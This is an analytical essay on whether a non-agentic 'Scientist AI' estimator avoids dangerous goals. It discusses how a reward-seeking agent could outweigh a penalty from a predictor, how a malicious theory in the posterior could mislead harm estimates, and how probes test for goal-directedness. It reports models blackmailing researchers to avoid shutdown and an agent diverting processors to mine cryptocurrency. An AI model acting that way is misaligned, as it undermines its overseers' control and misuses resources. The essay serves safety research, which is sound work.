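Cohen and Hutter write about systems that imitate people. They mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would allow human extinction if they gained it. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation, and training steadily pushes systems towards good imitation.

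One reader objected that nobody knows what a person would do with such power, because no one has had it. The reader still thought imitation was probably safe, because it was unlikely to produce a system that powerful.

Neither argument covers a general estimator. As *Conditioning Predictive Models* explains, a system trained only to imitate people has no reason to exceed their abilities, whereas a predictor can describe what more capable people would produce if they existed. The Scientist AI goes further, because it estimates whether statements are true, including statements about plans that no human could devise. A dangerous estimator would have to be a poor approximation of the posterior, rather than a poor imitation of a person, and the safety theorem has to establish how rare that is. The case against internal agents still applies, because it depends on the system making predictions and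 hardly at all on what it predicts.

A predictor without aims can also fail to restrain a system that has them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that penalizing a reward-seeking agent for acting unlike a trusted person becomes unreliable if a Bayesian predictor stands in for the person. This could happen if an honest predictor gives a 1% chance to some strange action in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that always takes the action incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which a large enough reward outweighs.

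### When the posterior itself contains an agent

Bengio and colleagues accept that the posterior may include theories in which a malicious agent is acting. They argue that these theories make the system more cautious, because a theory that correctly describes the agent also predicts the harm it does.

Suppose the probability of serious harm is 0.001 if the system withholds an answer. If the system releases it, the probability is still 0.001 under a theory with no malicious agent, but 0.5 under a theory with one. If the malicious theory has a weight of 10%, the average after release is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.051. The log-odds of harm rise by about 4.0, so a guardrail that allows a rise of at most 1 withholds the answer. It would do so if the malicious theory had any weight above roughly one in 290. If that theory came to dominate, users could also ask the estimator how it explains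 the data.

This reply works for a theory that treats the agent as part of the world. The broadcast theory is different because it predicts whatever its inhabitants choose to send. Malicious inhabitants could send "this answer is harmless", which would lower the estimate of harm, and the theory's explanations might be as misleading as its forecasts.

Averaging still limits the damage, since the broadcast theory would need half the total weight to halve an estimate of harm. But a small weight can greatly raise an estimate that should be low. With 10% of the weight, the theory could raise the probability that a worthless drug is effective from 0.001 to about 0.1. So the prior has to make such theories rare, and the outcome depends on the comparison of 260 and 340 bits.

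If the posterior is wrong, a better estimator reproduces the mistake more closely. Training doesn't penalise the error, so neither longer training nor a larger network removes it. The theorem's bound doesn't cover it either, because the theorem uses the same posterior to define danger. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question and don't settle it. Developers could correct the posterior only by changing the prior, gathering better data or labelling it more accurately.

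### Tests on predictors and tests on agents

Most evidence that AI systems act on goals nobody gave them comes from agents. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that learning to imitate human text gives a model the beginnings of goal-directed behaviour, which reinforcement learning then develops. Its examples include Claude Opus 3 complying with harmful requests to avoid a threatened consequence, several models resorting to blackmail when researchers threatened to shut them down, and an agent at Alibaba that diverted company processors to mine cryptocurrency. These models had been trained further after learning to predict text, and those in the last two cases were acting through tools. The examples therefore can't show whether the tendency would have appeared in a pure predictor, and LawZero acknowledges that such studies often don't identify its source.

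Models that have only learned to predict text are a closer comparison. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) measures the probability that a model completes a sentence beginning "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a denial of inner experience. After training on about four trillion tokens (word fragments) of text prediction, the probability was still near zero. The model could play a chatbot that made the denial if a story called for one, but it didn't make the denial by default. Fine-tuning on another 0.65 billion tokens, less than a five-thousandth as many, then multiplied the probability by about 200.

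This supports the distinction between depicting an agent and being one, although a habit of self-description is much less than an aim. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the model learned from example responses, without a reward for the effects of its answers. Banning such rewards therefore isn't enough to stop a model from taking on a character. The Scientist AI records text as something a particular person said, which is meant to prevent this.

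A model can become more capable before any reinforcement learning. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) introduces a test of how well a model handles agents' tasks, which can distinguish earlier from later stages of its initial training. But from the third of five stages, the training data included records resembling agents at work, so the model wasn't learning from ordinary text alone. Predicting the next step of a task well enough to perform it also doesn't give a model a goal of its own.

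Looking inside a network is more promising, but the results are easy to misread. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares agents' moves on a grid with the best possible moves, and uses probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) to recover the distance to the goal and the planned actions. The same probes might well find goals inside a pure estimator, because an estimator that predicts a person's route has to represent where the person is going. Evidence that the estimator had its own aims would have to go further, such as a single goal that influenced answers to unrelated questions, or errors that varied depending on who would read the answer.

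Nobody appears to have published such a test on a network trained only to match a posterior. Bengio and colleagues don't want to build the Scientist AI from an existing language model, but suggest that researchers could retrain one towards the posterior as an experiment and compare its safety and accuracy with those of other models. The experiment would also show whether a character installed by fine-tuning survives the change of objective.
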